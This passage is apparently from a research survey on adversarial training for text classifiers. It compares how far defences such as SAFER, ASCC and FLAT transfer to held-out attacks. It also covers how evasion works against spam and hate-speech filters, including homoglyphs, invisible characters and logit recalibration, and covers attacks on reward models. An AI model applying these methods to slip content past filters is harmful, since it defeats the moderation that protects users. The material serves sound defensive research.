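SAFER, DNE and ASCC each lost more than half of their benefit against TextFooler when the attacker used different synonyms. Ordinary BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. SAFER's gain over ordinary BERT fell from 27.5 points to 12.7, DNE's from 25.8 to 9.6, and ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1. DNE lost three quarters of its benefit against TextBugger, under which ordinary BERT kept 23.5% accuracy.

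An attack can succeed even if the defender's synonym set is missing only one word. Suppose the attacker may replace "contrived" with "artificial", "forced", "strained" or "engineered", but the defender's set contains only the first three. After training, the classifier might give a negative review a 90% probability of being negative with any of those three words, but only 45% with "engineered". The attacker needs one query to discover this. If three words in the review each have four possible substitutes, and the defender has trained on three of the four for each word, there are 4³ = 64 ways to replace all three words. Only 3³ = 27 of them use only substitutes from training. The other 37 contain at least one new word, and the attacker can search for the most harmful of these.

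With DNE and ASCC, the missing word may lie outside the region that the training covers. In the earlier convex hull example, "film" was at (1, 1), "movie" at (3, 1) and "picture" at (1, 5). Every mixture (x, y) of the three satisfies 2x + y ≤ 7. If "flick" had the vector (4, 3), 2x + y would be 11, so no mixture of the three could produce it. The classifier might still handle "flick" correctly because the word's vector is close to the others. This may be why the three defences kept some of their benefit.

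The attacker's and defender's synonym sets overlapped considerably. The attacker took synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, and the defender took them from GloVe, a standard table of word vectors. About 70% of the words in the defender's set also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and the attacker's set contained 73% of the defender's synonyms for those words. Li, Xu and colleagues don't report what share of the attacker's synonyms the defender had trained on, although that share matters more for protection.

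The two sets probably also differed in quality. A word's neighbours in GloVe can include its opposite, while counter-fitting pushes opposites apart. A defender who trains on GloVe neighbours may therefore miss some of the attacker's words and also train on substitutes that change the meaning. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

Even with the attacker's synonym set, none of the three methods matched the 51.5% accuracy that FreeLB++ kept under TextFooler. FreeLB++ trains without word replacements, so every word-level attack is left out of its training. However, Li, Xu and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave it the highest accuracy under their attacks, so the attacks may still have influenced its settings.

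### Training on TextFooler

Chen and Ji (2022) also tested held-out attacks in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*. They attacked a classifier's training texts with TextFooler, retrained the classifier on the original and altered texts, and repeated this three to five times. They then tested the retrained classifier with six other attacks on the short film-review sentences of SST-2. These attacks included IGA, a refinement of the genetic attack, and CLARE, which uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words.

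Chen and Ji compared this training with their own method, FLAT. They argue that a classifier can label an original text and its altered version correctly for different reasons. In their example, a classifier labels a positive review correctly because of "clever", and the altered version correctly because of "cinema", a neutral word. It then mislabels a negative review that also contains "cinema".

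FLAT gives every word w in the vocabulary an importance score φ(w) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the word's embedding by it. During training, it adds a penalty proportional to

Σ |φ(w) − φ(w′)|,

where the sum runs over each replaced word w and its substitute w′. If "fantastic" had a score of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.4, the pair would add 0.5 to the sum. The scores belong to the words and not to particular sentences, so a correction made in one review carries over to others.

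The table gives accuracy under attack for BERT and a convolutional network.

| Attack | BERT: ordinary | BERT: TextFooler training | BERT: FLAT | Convolutional: ordinary | Convolutional: TextFooler training | Convolutional: FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (training attack) | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 37.1% |
| PWWS | 11.7% | 13.0% | 15.9% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% |
| Genetic attack | 32.2% | 34.5% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 16.4% | 55.0% |
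| IGA | 9.7% | 10.9% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 6.3% | 46.4% |
| PSO | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| CLARE | 0.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| BAE | 35.3% | 36.7% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 48.4% |

Ordinary adversarial training barely changed BERT's accuracy under the held-out attacks, and it slightly lowered the convolutional network's accuracy under four of the six. But it added less than one point against TextFooler itself, so there was little protection to transfer to other attacks. The same training worked much better on AG News, where it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.8% to 30.7%. Testing held-out attacks on AG News would have been more informative, but Chen and Ji's comparison covers only SST-2.

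FLAT raised the convolutional network's accuracy by 35 points under TextFooler and by about as much under PWWS, the genetic attack and IGA. The gain was 16 points under CLARE, 11 under BAE and 5 under PSO. FLAT therefore protected best against held-out attacks that used a thesaurus or an embedding table, and less well against those that used a language model or HowNet. However, these figures may depend on one unusually successful training run. When Chen and Ji trained the same network with FLAT on PWWS examples, its accuracy under PWWS was only 14.8%, compared with 42.6% after training on TextFooler examples.

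### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies test word-level attacks left out of training, and most of those have a weakness that makes their results hard to interpret. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) trained five language models to classify sentiment in Bangla, using either paraphrases or texts translated into English and back. TextFooler then succeeded in 33.5% of cases after training on paraphrases and 32.0% after training on back-translations, while BAE succeeded in 56.2% and 54.8%, respectively. They had not yet attacked the models without adversarial training, so these figures don't show whether the training helped.

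*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* includes a defence called ATFL, which trains on examples from a fast gradient-based attack. On IMDB, it raised a recurrent network's accuracy from 0.2% to 72.2% under PWWS, from 1.6% to 75.5% under the genetic attack and from 0.3% to 74.0% under PSO. These gains may overstate its protection against held-out attacks, because the paper also describes a fixed perturbation set for these tests, made up of each word's eight nearest neighbours in GloVe. If all the attacks drew on this set, they searched in different ways but used substitutes familiar from training, as in the earlier tests of DNE and ASCC.

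A classifier may remain vulnerable to an attack even when its developers know exactly how the attack works. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, synonym replacement was among the three hardest attacks to defend against, even though the teams had access to the code that generated it.

The clearest recent evidence comes from models that score texts instead of classifying them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied several such models, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeded if its edits made a worse answer score higher than a better one. They trained a reward model on examples from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements, and then tested it against an attack that takes replacements from a masked language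 model.

The training reduced HotFlip's own success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%. The held-out attack still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, but it needed an average of 76 edits instead of 49, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits and 256 candidate texts per round, far more than most tests on classifiers allow. They warn that a smaller budget can make a defence look stronger than it is, as a query limit can in tests on classifiers.

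Protection carries over more completely between some attacks that alter spelling. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that a BERT spam filter trained on inserted characters came within 2.3 points of a fully trained one on five similar attacks. It did not come that close on attacks that worked differently.

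## Does it protect against other kinds of attack?

Training on one kind of edit often gives some protection against other kinds. In the experiments that measured this, the protection ranged from none to almost as much as training on those other kinds directly gives. This matters because attackers can choose whether to replace words, edit characters, add text or rephrase whole sentences.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, define how well a detector D generalises by its worst case,

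Gen(D) = min over a in 𝒜 of P(D, a),

where 𝒜 is the set of all text attacks and P(D, a) is the detector's performance under attack a. A detector that keeps 90% accuracy under synonym swaps and 10% under misspellings scores 10%. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, because people keep inventing new attacks, so researchers estimate it from a handful of them.

### How character edits change the word pieces

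A classifier that has learned to handle synonym swaps has not necessarily learned to handle misspellings. A good synonym swap puts in a word with a similar embedding, but a misspelling can introduce the embedding of an unrelated word. BERT's tokenizer, the program that splits a text into word pieces, works through each word from left to right and always takes the longest piece in its vocabulary. "Winner" is a single piece with its own embedding. The misspelling "winer" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "wine" and "r", and the classifier receives the embeddings of those pieces instead of the embedding of "winner".

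Homoglyphs are characters from other scripts that look like the ones they replace. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look the same on a screen, but computers store them under different code numbers, so a tokenizer treats them as different characters. The word breaks into fragments around the Cyrillic letter if the tokenizer's vocabulary includes it, and otherwise BERT's tokenizer replaces the whole word with a marker for unknown text. In an example that Chai and colleagues reproduce, an attacker hid the word "trash" from a hate-speech classifier with one Cyrillic letter, one Cherokee letter and a Latin alpha. They also cite an attack with look-alike and invisible characters that cut the accuracy of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from 91.8% to 13.1%.

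Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen but can split a word in two for the tokenizer. BERT's standard tokenizer deletes many of them before splitting the text, while RoBERTa's keeps them. This probably explains why two spam filters published by other developers performed so differently when *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested them. The one built on DistilBERT, which uses BERT's tokenizer, caught 91.3% of spam messages with invisible characters. The one built on RoBERTa caught only 17.6%, although it caught at least 58.7% under every visible edit.

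The researchers sent ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone to test whether phones deliver such characters. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact over both SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Control characters that make the phone display text in a different order from how it is stored failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted them.

### Two kinds of edit in training, seven more in testing

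The same researchers then trained their own BERT filter on SMS messages from 2012 to 2024. They set aside 300 spam messages and altered them in nine ways. The visible edits changed only words among the 500 most frequent in spam, and did not change links or phone numbers.

For the transfer test, they took 10% of the spam in the training set, made copies with inserted letters and copies with invisible characters, added these to the original training data, and retrained BERT. They also trained a second version of BERT on all nine kinds of edit. The table gives the share of altered spam that each filter caught.

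| Edit | Ordinary training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (one of the two) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (one of the two) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Symbols for letters, such as "0" for "o" | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
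| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Reordering characters | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The filter trained on two kinds of edit was also tested on five visible edits left out of its training, where it came within 2.3 points of the filter trained on all nine kinds. On look-alike letters, it improved by 38 points but remained 19.8 points behind. The researchers conclude that protection transfers almost completely within a family of edits and much less beyond it. They attribute the gap to look-alikes being the only one of the seven held-out edits that introduces letters from another script.

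The numbers support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. Ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the spam with visible edits, so there was little left to gain. A fairer measure of transfer is the share of the possible gain:

(trained on two kinds − ordinary) / (trained on all nine − ordinary).

This gives (79.7 − 41.3) / (99.5 − 41.3), or 66%, for look-alike letters and above 90% for deleted and swapped letters. It gives only 50% for added spaces, which the researchers count as the same family as inserted letters. That 50% is uncertain, because the gap of 2.3 points is about seven of the 300 messages. The remaining risk is clearly higher for look-alike letters, since one altered message in five still got through.

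The researchers also put word replacement in the same family as letter insertion, although replacing a word is a word-level edit. The filter's result on replaced words is therefore a small test of whether protection against character edits transfers to word edits. The result improved by two points, but ordinary BERT already made few errors on the replaced words.

All these figures come from altered messages that the researchers generated before they retrained the filter. They did not search for new edits that would fool the retrained version, so the results apply to a spammer who alters messages without testing them on the filter first. An attacker who can query the filter may do much better, just as new attacks on A2T-trained BERT succeeded far more often than old examples did.

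### Combining several filters

An edit that breaks up a word for one tokenizer may leave it recognisable to another, so the researchers also combined three filters of different designs: the BERT model trained on two kinds of edit, a recurrent network, and fastText, a simple and fast classifier. They counted a message as spam if any of the three flagged it.

When spam was disguised with look-alike letters, fastText alone caught 33.4% of it, the recurrent network caught 72.4%, and BERT, adversarially trained on two other kinds of edit, caught 79.7%. Together, the three models caught 88.6%. With ordinary BERT in place of the retrained one, they caught 83.4%, still more than the retrained BERT alone. Combining designs therefore helped more here than adversarial training did, and doing both worked best.

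The recurrent network contributed a lot because it was unusually steady. It caught between 72% and 77% of the spam under eight of the nine edits, perhaps because it treated any altered word as unknown and decided from the remaining words. But the three filters often missed the same messages. If their errors had been independent, the share of look-alike spam that escaped all three would have been

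0.666 × 0.276 × 0.203 ≈ 0.04,

and the trio would have caught about 96%.

The voting rule matters even more than the choice of filters. The trio caught only 48.6% of the look-alike spam when two of the three filters had to agree, and 20.6% when all three had to agree. Letting any single filter block a message also causes more false alarms.

### From misspellings to word replacement

A search-based attack is a stricter test. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa on one-line film reviews and used adversarial data augmentation with DeepWordBug. This attack finds the words that matter most to the classifier, then substitutes, inserts, deletes or swaps letters in them. They tested the retrained model against DeepWordBug and three word-level attacks. They also tested models trained with PGD, which shifts embeddings,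 and ASCC, which uses mixtures of synonyms. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Ordinary training | DeepWordBug augmentation | PGD | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 20.1% | 37.4% | 26.1% | 26.8% |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 20.4% | 26.1% | 26.7% | 23.5% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 17.8% | 22.4% | 19.9% | 15.1% |
| BAE (words that fit the context) | 31.4% | 34.7% | 33.7% | 33.6% |

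Augmentation raised accuracy by 17 points under DeepWordBug, about six under PWWS, between four and five under TextFooler, and three under BAE. So between a fifth and a third of the benefit carried over to word replacement. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on reviews with garbled key words learns to use more of the other words. In the SMS test, training on character edits seemed to work as well against word replacements as training on the replacements themselves, but the replacements were weak to begin with.

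ASCC, by contrast, trains on synonyms but raised accuracy under misspellings by almost seven points and lowered it under TextFooler by almost three. The drop may be partly chance, because the TextFooler figure has a reported spread of about two points. PGD, which uses no synonyms, also helped more against misspellings than against TextFooler.

Direct training on misspellings does not always work either. Arockiaraj and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment that fine-tuned models on small samples of examples that had exposed their weaknesses. This largely fixed failures on negation and on sentences with many words in common, but barely improved performance on spelling errors.

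### From word replacement to misspellings and rephrasing

Chai and colleagues tested several word-level defences on BERT against four attacks. They used PHEME, a set of 6,425 tweets about news events that journalists had labelled as rumours or not. DeepWordBug edits characters, and TFAdjusted, a stricter variant of TextFooler, swaps in synonyms. TREPAT has a large language model rephrase parts of the text, then applies the most effective combination of the resulting edits. ExplainDrive uses an explanation method to find the words that most affect the classifier's output, then alters them at more than one level. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over 20 repetitions.

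| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| SAFER | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| FTML | 43.9% | 43.8% | 47.3% | 64.5% |
| Fast adversarial training | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

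SAFER uses random synonym swaps, and FTML moves the embeddings of synonyms closer together and away from those of other words. Neither defense trains on misspellings, but both helped almost as much against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, as against TFAdjusted, which replaces them with synonyms. SAFER lowered DeepWordBug's success rate by 10 points and TFAdjusted's by 11, and FTML lowered them by 13 and 14. Both attacks depend on altering a few influential words, so a classifier that relies less on any single word should resist both.

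Neither defence helped against TREPAT, whose success rate rose slightly. Rephrasing can change many words and their order at once, and a list of synonyms covers few of these changes. Fast adversarial training did almost nothing on the tweets against any of the four attacks. It had also helped little against MAYA, a rephrasing attack. The method needs long training to work well, so a short run could explain the poor results on the tweets.

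Attacks that add phrases pose another problem, because they leave the original words in place. Arockiaraj and colleagues put phrases such as "wondrously radiant vitality" in front of negative film-review sentences and lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 89% to as little as 12%. Training on synonyms can teach a classifier to treat "radiant" and "glowing" alike, but then either word can mislead it. To resist the added phrase, the classifier has to give less weight to praise unrelated to the rest of the sentence.

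### Is protection confined to the attacks used in training?

Chai and colleagues write that the robustness from adversarial training is "mostly confined to attacks seen during training". They argue that the method needs an existing attack to generate its examples, so it can't prepare a classifier for attacks that nobody has invented yet. They make this claim in their review of earlier work, without a measurement to support it.

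The claim fits the film-review experiment, where DeepWordBug training lost at least two thirds of its benefit against word replacement. It fits the SMS results less well, since training on inserted letters and invisible characters gave two thirds of the possible gain against look-alikes. On the tweets, adversarial training lowered the four success rates by 6, 10, 4 and 12 points. If one of these attacks had supplied the training examples and the claim held strictly, that attack's success rate should have fallen sharply while the others hardly moved. The falls were modest and fairly even, so the larger problem was that the training gave little protection against any of the four attacks.

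#### Training on three families

Another experiment by Chai and colleagues bears more directly on the claim. They altered each training text with DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted or TREPAT, chosen at random, so the examples included misspellings, synonyms and rephrased sentences. They then tested their detector, ARHOCD, on new texts altered in the same three ways and on texts altered by ExplainDrive, which they left out of training.

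ARHOCD combines BERT with four related networks. A language model generates several new versions of the input, and all five networks classify the original and the new versions. Another small network weights each prediction. Adversarial training alternates between the five classifiers and this weighting network, using separate texts for each so that the weighting network doesn't learn to rely on classifiers' predictions for texts they have already memorised.

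Adding adversarial training lowered the success rate of the three known attacks from 13.6% to 10.6%, and that of ExplainDrive, the held-out attack, from 16.8% to 13.2%. Both are reductions of about 22%, so the full benefit carried over to ExplainDrive. But ExplainDrive edits text at several levels, and training had already covered edits at every level. The test therefore shows transfer to a new attack, but not necessarily to a new family of attacks. As in the SMS study, the researchers ran every detector on the same prepared texts, which are easier to withstand than a new search against each detector.

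After training, with BERT as the only classifier in the system, the three known attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time on average and ExplainDrive 30.7%, or 2.1 times as often. ExplainDrive was already the stronger attack against ordinary BERT, where it succeeded 1.4 times as often as the other three did on average. Its greater strength probably explains part of the gap after training, and the rest suggests that the protection was weaker against the new attack.

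Training on more kinds of edit does not always improve protection against each kind. In the SMS experiment, the filter trained on all nine kinds caught 94.6% of the spam with invisible characters, about the same as ordinary BERT, while the filter trained on two kinds caught 98.7%. The difference is about 12 of 300 messages.

#### Rewriting the text before classifying it

The last row of the tweet table comes from a defence that needs no examples of attacks. Chai and colleagues prompt Llama, Meta's open language model, to rewrite the input several times without changing its meaning. BERT then classifies the input and the rewrites, and the defence averages the probabilities. Suppose BERT gives a misspelt rumour a 30% probability of being a rumour, and gives four rewrites 80%, 70%, 90% and 60%. The average is 66%, so with a threshold of 50% the defence flags the tweet. A rewrite can remove a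 misspelling or an odd synonym even if the defender doesn't know which attack produced it.

This lowered ExplainDrive's success rate to 31.9%, compared with 63.4% for adversarial training, and it also worked better than adversarial training against the other three attacks. It gave the least relative protection against TREPAT, whose success rate fell by less than half. TREPAT already uses a language model to reword the text, so rewording it again has no obvious errors to correct.

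Chai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer with N rewritten versions:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1) δ²].

Here σ² is the variance of the classifier's probability across texts with the same meaning, and δ is the distance between its average and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, the bound is 80% with four rewritten versions and 90% with nine. However, the variance of the average shrinks this quickly only if the versions' errors are independent. All the versions start from the same altered text, so they may repeat the same misleading wording, and more versions would then help less than the formula implies.

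## Are the measured gains real?

Some of the gains are real, but several of the largest are partly or wholly measurement errors. A defence can raise accuracy under attack by making the classifier's errors harder to find, without removing them. An attack can also change a text so much that the original label no longer applies, in which case the classifier's new answer isn't an error.

### How overconfidence hinders an attack

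Most word-level attacks look for replacements that lower the classifier's confidence a little at a time. The classifier computes this confidence from raw scores, called logits, one for each category. With two categories, the probability of the one with the higher logit is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T)),

where g is the gap between the logits and T is the temperature, which is normally 1.

Suppose replacing one word reduces the gap between the two logits from 2 to 1.5. At a temperature of 1, confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.82, so the attacker keeps the replacement and tries another word. At a temperature of 0.1, both probabilities round to 1.000000, and the attacker sees no progress. The classifier gives the same answers at both temperatures, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which is higher.

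Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of a DeBERTa classifier after ordinary training and changed nothing else. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4% on one-line film reviews and from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News. None of this gain is real, because every altered text that fooled the classifier before still fools it. A very high temperature, which gives all categories almost equal probability, raised accuracy to 59.2% on AG News but only to 21.0% on the film reviews.

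The researchers also compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each review for the normal and the overconfident classifier. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With two categories and exact arithmetic, changing the temperature should hardly affect this order, so the low correlation is probably due to rounding. Computers often store such probabilities to only about seven digits.

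#### Overconfidence by accident

Some versions of adversarial training make a classifier overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed this with DDi-AT, a method from image recognition that combines several perturbations of each input to choose the direction of the parameter update. They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the parameter gradient to the same length at every update. Ordinary gradients shrink as the loss approaches zero, but normalised ones don't, so they probably keep pushing the logits apart on texts the classifier already labels correctly. Gradient clipping, a more common technique that shortens only gradients above a limit, left confidence at its usual level.

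When the researchers added gradient normalisation to PGD training, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 19.9% to 58.0%. Average confidence on unaltered reviews also rose, from 97.6% to 99.96%, although the classifier was right only about 89% of the time.

### Attacks after recalibration

An attacker who can see the logits can undo the distortion. The simplest way is to collect some labelled texts and find the temperature that makes their correct labels most probable:

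Tₐ = argmin over T of −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; T).

In the example above, the classifier's temperature of 0.1 turned gaps of 2 and 1.5 into gaps of 20 and 15. An attacker who divides the larger gaps by 10 gets confidences of 0.88 and 0.82 again. The attack then runs on the rescaled outputs, and the texts it finds also fool the original classifier, because rescaling doesn't change which label the classifier picks.

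The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy under attack on one-line film reviews, before and after the attacker recalibrates.

| Training | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after | PWWS: before | PWWS: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, temperature lowered afterwards | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
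| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

PGD with gradient normalisation seemed to add 40 points under TextFooler, but recalibration removed all of them. Under PWWS, about five points of an apparent 44-point gain remained. Without normalisation, recalibration made almost no difference to the gains from PGD, FreeLB, ASCC or augmentation with DeepWordBug, so those gains don't come from overconfidence, but most were only a few points.

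The paper reports a similar drop for ASCC with gradient normalisation, from 54.3% to 15.1% under TextFooler. However, the recalibrated figures for this variant are identical to those for ASCC without normalisation under all four attacks, including the spread between runs, so they may not be a separate measurement.

Overconfidence can also reverse the ranking of defences. Raina and colleagues trained DDi-AT with three, five and seven gradient steps per perturbation. Before recalibration, accuracy under PWWS was 61%, 56% and 40%, so the three-step version looked best. After recalibration, accuracy was 23%, 31% and 31%, making the three-step version the weakest.

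Choosing the temperature from labelled texts did not work on the underconfident classifier, whose confidence stayed at almost exactly 50%. For such cases, the researchers attack a set of validation texts at different temperatures and choose the temperature that leaves the lowest accuracy. On the film reviews, this brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%. The attacks require many near-identical queries, which the operator of an online classifier might notice and block, while the simpler labelled-text method requires only the classifier's answers to ordinary texts.

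Both methods need the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. A service that shows only rounded probabilities provides neither, so overconfidence could give it some practical protection. The attacker could still switch to a hard-label attack, which needs only the predicted category.

Recalibration has not settled whether the larger gains from adversarial training are real. On AG News, PGD and FreeLB without normalisation raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 45.9% and 44.1% respectively, but Raina and colleagues don't report recalibrated figures for these models. They also did not test FreeLB++.

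### Training at a higher temperature

As a remedy, Raina and colleagues divide the logits by a high temperature during training only. At a training temperature of 200, the classifier needs a logit gap of 400 to reach the probability that a gap of 2 normally gives, so it learns to push the logits much further apart. When the temperature returns to 1, the classifier is extremely overconfident, so they recalibrate it before attacking it. The table gives accuracy under attack after recalibration. All four models used gradient normalisation.

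| Training | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary at temperature 200 | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| PGD | 33.7% | 17.7% | 25.2% | 25.7% |
| PGD at temperature 200 | 34.8% | 24.6% | 31.5% | 31.8% |

The higher temperature helped more than PGD did, and adding PGD to it brought no further gain. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the 26.8% figure has a reported spread of 4.6 points between runs.

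The researchers suggest that the wider gap makes the category harder to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the logits by 200 would also widen the gap without changing any answer. The researchers leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

Raising the training temperature also doesn't always help. On AG News, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only 10,000 of the training texts, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. On MRPC, the sentence-pair dataset, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy from 38.8% to 43.9%, but a temperature of 50 lowered it to 31.9%.

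#### The high scores in the 2025 benchmark

These results cast doubt on the best scores in Wang and Lin's benchmark, which belong to TTSO and TTSO++. Both methods train at a temperature of about 10. If the temperature returns to 1 for testing, the classifier is overconfident in the same way as one whose temperature was lowered to 0.1. Wang and Lin don't mention recalibration in their account of the experiments.

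In Raina and colleagues' test at a temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.6% to 26.8% after recalibration. Ordinary training scored 17.8%, so the gain shrank from 39 points to nine. They also trained BERT on one-line film reviews at a temperature of 10, the setting closest to Wang and Lin's. After recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 25.9%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. Wang and Lin report an increase from 3.9% to 35.3% for the same model and dataset. The two experiments must differ in other ways, since their ordinary BERT classifiers scored so differently, but a real gain of about five points is more plausible than one of 31.

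### Votes and random noise

Defences that classify several altered copies of a text, such as SAFER and RanMASK, can also hide progress from an attacker. Either method can average the logits for all the copies or count each copy's predicted label as one vote. Li, Xu and colleagues compared the two rules on AG News, with BERT as the classifier and TextFooler as the attack.

| Defence | Accuracy with averaged logits | Accuracy with votes |
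|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

They distrust the difference because votes hide small changes in confidence. Suppose replacing a word with a synonym lowers the confidence of all 100 copies from 0.88 to 0.82. The average also falls by 0.06, but the vote remains 100 to 0. If no synonym changes the vote, the attack moves on to the next word.

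The two versions of RanMASK support this explanation. Hiding 5% of the words leaves the copies almost identical, so they nearly always vote alike, and voting added 47 points over averaging the logits. The gain was only ten points with 90% hidden, where the copies differ and the vote can shift gradually. With averaged logits, the 5% version was hardly better than ordinary BERT, which kept 19.1% accuracy under attack.

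Li, Xu and colleagues believe that voting makes a classifier harder to attack in practice, but they consider the comparison unfair because researchers have no effective attack on voting ensembles. They recommend averaging logits when testing new defences, and did so in their main comparison. They don't report testing the voting version on the texts that fooled the averaging version, which would be a further check. Clean accuracy was the same under both rules, which suggests that the two seldom disagree.

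*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFooler, a defence that deliberately confuses the attacker. It requires no training and adds fresh random noise to the network's internal vectors at every query. The attack's estimate of each word's importance then varies around its true value, so the attack may use its queries on the wrong words.

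Suppose "contrived" has a true importance of 0.35 and "impossibly" 0.20, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.15. The attack then ranks the two words in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If the attacker repeated each measurement 16 times and averaged the results, the standard deviation would fall to a quarter of its original value, and the order would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. The ranking would then take 16 times as many queries.

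Hoang and colleagues write that when the noise added by AdvFooler is small, texts that fool the original classifier also fool the noisy one. The errors therefore remain, although standard attacks find fewer of them. On IMDB, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1%, and the attack made six times as many queries. Hoang and colleagues report that the defence also helps against hard-label attacks and attacks with access to the network.

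The same noise nearly erased the measured advantage of adversarial training on IMDB. Without noise, BERT trained with FreeLB kept 28.9% accuracy under TextFooler, 17 points more than ordinary BERT. With noise, the FreeLB model kept 50.3% and ordinary BERT kept 49.1%. On AG News, FreeLB's lead stayed at 13 points.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

All the figures so far rest on the assumption that the original label still applies to the altered text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with human readers in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They collected altered reviews from TextFooler's attack on BERT and the genetic attack on a recurrent network.

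Earlier studies often asked readers how similar two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this wording is misleading, because two long passages may seem similar even if a few changed words reverse the meaning. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and set an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid example. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

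In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling", "romantic" to "sappy" and "ride" to "motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and a human reader's judgment might too. In another review, "great character interaction" became "gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is odd but doesn't sound negative, so BERT's new prediction is probably an error. A low rating for meaning preservation therefore doesn't always show that the correct label has changed.

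Results are more favourable in studies that ask readers to choose the label, at least on long reviews. For *TF-Attack* (2024), which introduces an attack on large language models, ten crowd workers labelled 100 successful adversarial examples from two film-review datasets. Their labels matched the original for 93% of the unaltered IMDB reviews and 87% of the altered ones. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a drop of only two percentage points on IMDB, also from 100 examples. The graduate students in Ivgi and Berant's study had the same drop on IMDB.

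These results are compatible with the low ratings that Morris and colleagues found. Changing a word in a long review can alter its details without changing the overall verdict, but the verdict of a one-line review may depend on a single adjective. The readers in the *TF-Attack* study gave the altered IMDB reviews an average similarity score of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the altered one-line reviews.

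The label studies have a weakness, however, because the researchers in each were testing their own attack. In the *TF-Attack* study, they also removed ratings that differed widely from the rest before averaging. This may guard against careless workers, but it could also remove the texts whose label is unclear.

#### How invalid texts affect the measured gain

If readers accept only a share v of the texts that fooled the classifier, a corrected figure is

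accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − v × attack success rate).

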